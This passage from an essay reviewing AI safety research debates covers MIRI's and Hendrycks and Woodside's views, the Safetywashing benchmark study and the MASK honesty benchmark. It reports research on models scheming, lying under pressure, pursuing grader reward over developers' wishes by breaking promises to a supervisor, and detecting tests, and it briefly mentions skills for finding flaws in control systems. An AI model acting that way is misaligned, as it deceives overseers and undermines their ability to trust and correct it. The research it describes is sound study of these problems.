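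Yudkowsky explained why this could be fatal. People survive the failures of weak systems and can learn from them, but nobody would survive to learn from the first unaligned system capable of killing everyone. Any alignment that developers achieve in safe conditions therefore has to carry over to dangerous conditions they could never test, and he expected a rapid gain in capability to break many safeguards at once. He did not think the problem was impossible, and wrote that people would work out which ideas hold up if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Researchers could try to produce the later problems in the laboratory ahead of time, but they would have to foresee all the lethal ones and find fixes that still worked once systems became dangerous.

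In his essay on the hard bits, Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans and thought most did not address the left turn. He described people who study "some local phenomenon of modern systems", such as whether a language model can answer moral questions, and call it alignment. That work resembles machine ethics, which the fourth post in the sequence recommends. But Soares also wanted a portfolio of approaches. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated attacks on the hard part, he would start to like the odds even if he expected each one to fail. He endorsed research into how models work internally, though he thought its current aims were too modest.

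Evolution is only one case, and Soares acknowledged that human developers can foresee trouble and adjust the training, which natural selection could not do. The argument about goals is stronger because it does not depend on the analogy with evolution. But it shows only that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good goals, not that training will usually produce bad ones.

### When trial and error misses the problem

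Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that a sudden jump is only one way for gradual improvement to go wrong. He reasoned that if engineers can find and fix the problems by trial and error, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails.

One such case is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the product looks better to the executive even as it gets worse for customers. Wentworth thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, similarly fixes the faults that raters notice while favouring those they overlook.

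In another example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, tests it and shares the plans. The generator works, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. A second AI could raise the question, but people would still have to know which AI to believe. Wentworth compared them to a medieval lord watching a stranger mix gunpowder. If one adviser warns of an explosion and another promises visions of distant places, the lord cannot tell who is right without dangerous experiments or knowledge he does not have. This difficulty is a serious problem for the sequence's reliance on standards, since a standard helps only to the extent that whoever applies it can judge correctly.

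Wentworth's division is too sharp. Trial and error can work well, badly or slowly, and researchers can sometimes turn a problem that seems untestable into one they can test. Some people who think gradual methods might work are not confident that they will. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether someone could start from a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. Its author still calls trying to build a superintelligence of this kind reckless and likely to fail.

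### What tests on present models can show

Yudkowsky's example of a problem that would not naturally appear in weak systems was an AI looking aligned to deceive its developers. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported behaviour consistent with this in several leading models and an early method for reducing it. The tests were artificial, so they do not quite contradict Yudkowsky. But they let researchers study the problem while the models were still weak enough to study safely, which was the hope expressed in the sequence. Yudkowsky had also guessed that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after this one, so by his estimate about half are still to come.

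*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more precise result. It tested whether OpenAI's o3 does what its developers want or what it believes its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model in training. Both motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one o3 is following. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped.

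Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In separate coding tests, the grader's influence grew over training, while the influence of users, developers and an invented European law relative to one another changed much less.

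These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also limits its claims to the kinds of task the researchers tested.

Supporters of gradual work can say that the study measured a previously abstract worry, and that the measure rose during training, early enough for developers to act on it. But the finding also fits MIRI's argument well. Training for capability made the models pursue the score more, and a model that pursues the score will do well on safety tests whether or not it is safe. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model what graders currently reward. They used invented documents partly because a model given a grader's preferences in its instructions may detect that it is being tested. One model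 sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward that.

Experiments like these can show that a problem exists, that some kind of training makes it worse, or that a fix fails. It is much harder to show that a fix will keep working in a system that could overpower its developers, because no present model is in that position and a model may detect that it is in a simulation. A long record of fixes that kept working in each new generation of models would be encouraging if capabilities grow smoothly, but less so if Soares is right about a jump.

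Soares admitted that his view is inconvenient because he expects little further warning before it is too late. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability without a left turn. He did not specify the levels, so nobody can tell whether models that help solve open problems in mathematics have passed them. His theory could still be true, but because it is so hard to test, it gives researchers very little they can use.

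### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI has since given up most of its technical work. It had made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. Soares wrote in 2020 that the 2017 effort had "largely failed". In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would probably put policy and communications before research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans.

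Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The second was that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. For example, the US Senate majority leader had opened a forum there by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than the alternatives.

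One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength. They wanted more experimental researchers and work on how regulators could use metrics, similar to what Hendrycks and Woodside had wanted.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such research to produce significant results in the time available. Abram Demski, a team member, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Some alignment research continued at MIRI, but a member of its communications team said that December that there was much less of it than before.

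All this supports the sequence's complaint that agent foundations was too slow, but not its proposed alternative. MIRI never concluded that experiments on current models would work instead. Bourgon says that Soares and Yudkowsky think humans at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all, and that they would rather halt AI development, find ways to make humans smarter, and leave alignment to those smarter humans.

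MIRI has kept to the new course. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes a year spent on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, meetings with policymakers and a draft international agreement. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million and, with other donations, roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. It also reports that by June 2026 MIRI's governance researchers had six papers due at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the big academic conferences where Hendrycks and Woodside had wanted more safety research.

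## Safety research without gains in general capabilities

Under their second pillar, Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to measure both how much a new safety method improves a safety property and how much it advances general capabilities, which they called its capabilities externalities. By general capabilities they meant broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and carrying out clear instructions. They left out specialised uses like climate modelling, as well as commercial value. A safer model may sell better and attract investment, but they thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They argued that anyone who consistently worried about it would also have to stop talking about extinction, since that draws attention to AI too.

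### Lifting the trend line

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) illustrated the rule with ImageNet. The general capability is the share of images that a model labels correctly. The safety property is anomaly detection, the ability to notice images unlike those the model trained on. A detector scores each image by how unusual it is. Researchers grade the detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

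More accurate models tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher can claim safety progress just by building a better classifier. But the trend line reaches only about 88% AUROC at perfect accuracy, which means that a detector shown one normal and one anomalous image would still misidentify the anomaly about 12% of the time. To exceed that, researchers need methods that improve detection at a given accuracy. One way is to change only how the detector calculates its score and leave the trained model alone, so that accuracy cannot rise.

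The 88% is an extrapolation, and the trend might not hold that far. But the rule doesn't depend on the exact figure, only on whether ordinary progress would leave a gap.

Hendrycks and Mazeika conceded that capabilities research sometimes helps safety. Pretraining, for example, made models more accurate and more robust. But they did not think safety researchers should therefore do such work, since plenty of other people already were. Some researchers said they needed more capable models to study long-term problems, and Hendrycks and Mazeika told them to wait for the rest of the field to build those models. They also doubted that a well-meaning company could reliably stay far enough ahead of its rivals to justify joining the race.

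### Truthfulness and human preferences

Some goals that sound like safety goals are partly about capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside, for example, split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, as when it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. It is honest if it reports what it believes. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is inaccurate but honest.

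Pragmatic AI Safety counts calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. An AI that was extremely good at finding the truth would be a general-purpose research tool, and people would probably use it to build better AI.

Hendrycks and Woodside distrusted learning from human preferences for the same reason. They thought asking people which summary they liked better was much like the work companies had long done to improve their products by collecting people's comparisons of translations, advertisements and search results. Such preferences can also be inconsistent, and may mean little in a world that advanced AI has transformed. They suggested teaching models about more lasting values, such as wellbeing, friendship and keeping promises. They expected this to add little to general capabilities, because ethical theories contain much less information about how to perform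 ordinary tasks.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer learning from human feedback, thought the rule was too strict. He and Hendrycks argued about it in January 2023 in the LessWrong comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing". Christiano disagreed because he thought the goal was to make systems safer at a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner does not help. But he also thought that avoiding all safety work with capabilities externalities would mean giving up realistic approaches in return for small delays.

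He compared a project that produces 1 unit of safety and 0 of capabilities with one that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, and he preferred the second. If a project's score is its safety gain minus X times its capabilities gain, the first scores 1 and the second scores 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is below 9. The example also shows a problem with the "safety-capabilities ratio" that Hendrycks and Mazeika had suggested improving, because any project with no capabilities gain has an infinite ratio, however small its safety gain.

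Hendrycks accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities was the underlying goal. But he argued that a rule to aim for minimal externalities would work better in practice than deciding case by case, even if people did not always meet it, because researchers face competition, large rewards for making models more capable, and the temptation to rationalize.

Christiano's numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose wishful thinking has tripled the estimate of the second project's safety gain and cut the estimate of its capabilities gain to a third. The true gains are then about 3.3 for safety and 3 for capabilities, and the project beats the cautious one only if X is below about 0.8.

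The two also disagreed about how much harm safety researchers had done. Hendrycks blamed an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, for making ChatGPT arrive far earlier and setting off a rush of investment. Christiano thought the hype came largely from OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to the public. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

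*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own, and that speeding up progress early in a period of exponential growth brings disaster noticeably closer. Christiano's estimate covers all the researchers together, so it partly answers the first point. But he called it a rough guess and invited people to check it against the facts of particular cases.

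Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "externalities". Christiano argued that honesty research must have them, because companies hesitate to release products that confidently state falsehoods. Hendrycks replied that honesty makes a product more valuable without making the model more intelligent. His definition makes externalities easier to measure, but it leaves out other ways that safety work can backfire, including some that no test of general capabilities would detect. For example, *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) warns that some alignment work could create a false sense of security, so that people neglect other precautions.

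Hendrycks's argument about bias seems strongest for people at AI companies, whose employers profit from smarter models. Christiano's argument is strong when the safety gain is large and other people would soon have made the same capabilities gain. Neither Hendrycks nor Christiano had a good estimate of X.

### Which benchmarks measure safety

CAIS studied how far existing safety benchmarks simply measure capabilities (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The paper's title, *Safetywashing*, refers to the practice of presenting capabilities progress as safety progress.

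They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capabilities. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two are swapped and the bottom two are swapped, the correlation is 80%.

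Ren and colleagues adjusted the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
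| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

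For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capabilities and the computing power used in training. They asked the creators of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with general capabilities, and asked developers to stop citing highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety.

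The MT-Bench result supports the sequence's argument about human preferences. The ETHICS result is awkward because Hendrycks had helped create that dataset and the sequence had recommended machine ethics as an alternative to learning preferences. Ren and colleagues suggested that knowing what is moral is a capability, separate from a tendency to act morally, but warned against relying on that distinction without measurement.

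Another result confirmed the fifth post's warning about calibration. Suppose one model is 50% confident in every answer and is right half the time, while another is 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.25 and the second 0.09, which makes the second look better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

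The sequence's rule concerns whether a safety method makes models more capable, whereas the study measured whether more capable models get better safety scores, so it does not quite test the rule. In anomaly detection, for example, scores rise with accuracy, but researchers can also improve them without changing accuracy. Although Ren and colleagues knew that researchers can hold the model fixed when they compare methods, they replied that such customs tend to fade. They gave the example of early work on corrupted images, which controlled for capabilities until later researchers gradually stopped doing so. A high correlation therefore shows how easily someone could pass off ordinary progress as safety, but not that any particular safety project speeds up AI.

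The correlations can also change. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had picked up more misconceptions, but still larger ones did better. The most capable models in the study included Llama-3 70B, which is far behind the systems of 2026, so the correlations need to be measured again. Ren and colleagues recommended doing this regularly.

Ren and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion about theory, calling it "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". They made an exception for speculation that identifies possible failures, and gave corrigibility as an example. For several areas, they set out verbal arguments on both sides and then showed that the data followed no simple pattern. This is decent evidence that such arguments are a poor guide to what a benchmark measures. But Hendrycks wrote the arguments for both sides, and the study did not ask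 theorists to predict the results. Theorists worried about a sharp left turn would hardly be surprised that MT-Bench measures capabilities, since they never thought that pleasing answers showed good goals. Ren and colleagues themselves noted that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

### Measuring lies

CAIS and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark called MASK to apply the distinction between accuracy and honesty. It is designed to detect when models say things they do not believe, whether or not their beliefs are true (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*).

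Each of the roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a reason to misstate it, for instance by asking for a press statement that would look better with a false figure. Separately, they ask neutral questions about the same fact three times to find out what the model believes. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record no belief. Another AI model reads the responses and extracts what each one asserts. The tested model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, but evasive answers do not count as lies.

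They evaluated 30 models and reported full results for some of them, none of which was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%).

Some of that second correlation may come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief cannot lie, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of the examples and a large one in 90%, and each lies in 40% of the cases where it has one. The small model's honesty score is 80% and the large one's is 64%, although they lie equally often when they have a belief.

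Ren and colleagues checked their method in two ways. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of a sample. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had told the truth, its answers matched their verdict 83.6% of the time. The fifth post had already listed the criticism that researchers goad models into lying in contrived situations, and it still applies. Several kinds of MASK prompt ask the model to write disinformation or continue a false draft, so a high score for lying may partly reflect obedience.

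They also tried to reduce lying. Telling Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its score by 12.2 percentage points, and a method that adjusts the model's internal representations raised it by 6.6. For the larger Llama-2-13B, the gains were 8.8 and 13.1 points. Neither method came close to eliminating lying. Later work on honesty, including *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), has used the benchmark.

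MASK is a good example of the kind of research Pragmatic AI Safety called for. It replaced a vague worry about deception with a numerical score that developers cannot raise just by training a larger model.

### From the list of problems to CAIS

In their fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside rated each research area from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and considered whether work on it would raise general capabilities. These are their ratings for the areas in alignment, robustness and monitoring:

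| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Expected effect on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 | Lowers them by default |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Easy to avoid raising them |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | Avoidable without task preferences |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | Could be large if poorly directed |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Almost none for images |
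| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | Especially easy to avoid raising them |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | None by default |
| Trojans (hidden behaviour) | 3 | 2 | 2 | Unlikely |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | None so far |

According to the post, nobody was working on automated moral philosophy in 2022, and people now disagree about whether anybody should. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that AI lacks skills needed for both philosophy and automated AI research, such as reasoning well where nobody can check the answer. One commenter replied that better philosophy would help capabilities research very little, since companies already train AI directly for that research. The commenter was more worried about skills that companies are not trying to teach but that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to control it. A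 standard capabilities score could easily fail to measure such skills.

CAIS has followed much of the list. MACHIAVELLI, which Hendrycks and Woodside helped create, measures how much power agents seek, and MASK measures honesty. CAIS has been more hopeful about transparency than the ratings suggest. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues introduced representation engineering, a method for reading and changing how a model represents concepts such as honesty, and the MASK researchers used a version of it.

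CAIS also tried to build the field by running courses, including AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, and by helping to organise a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS in 2022. It gave academics free use of a computing cluster, which addressed a problem described in the fifth post, that few academics could afford to study robustness in large models.

Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped the safety share of NeurIPS papers would rise from about 2% to more than 30%. A newer figure would depend heavily on which papers count as safety research. Including every paper on learning from human preferences would make the share much larger, but many of those papers are about capabilities by the standard of *Safetywashing*. Externalities would also matter more if the field reached the target. If the speedup Christiano estimated grew in proportion to the share of researchers working on safety, safety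 work by 30% of the field would speed up AI by up to 3%.

CAIS has been more politically active than most academic research groups, which fits the sequence's interest in institutions. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Unlike MIRI, CAIS continued a large technical research programme alongside this work.

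CAIS's capability benchmarks are harder to reconcile with the rule. In January 2025 CAIS and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions on which the leading models then scored below 10%. CAIS argued that scientists and policymakers needed a new way to track progress because models were scoring close to the maximum on older exams, including MMLU. *Safetywashing* similarly argues that benchmarks in general can provide information to guide policy. Anyone who follows the sequence's rule also needs some measure of general capabilities to tell whether a safety method has raised them.

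But Hendrycks and Woodside had argued that a good metric spurs a research community to work on a problem, and *Safetywashing* describes benchmarks as an implicit competition between developers. A hard exam that every model fails is an attractive target for them. CAIS can reasonably answer that developers already had many other targets, so one more made little difference, and that the information gained justified creating the exam. This answer relies on the kind of case-by-case weighing that Christiano defended and Hendrycks had advised safety researchers against.
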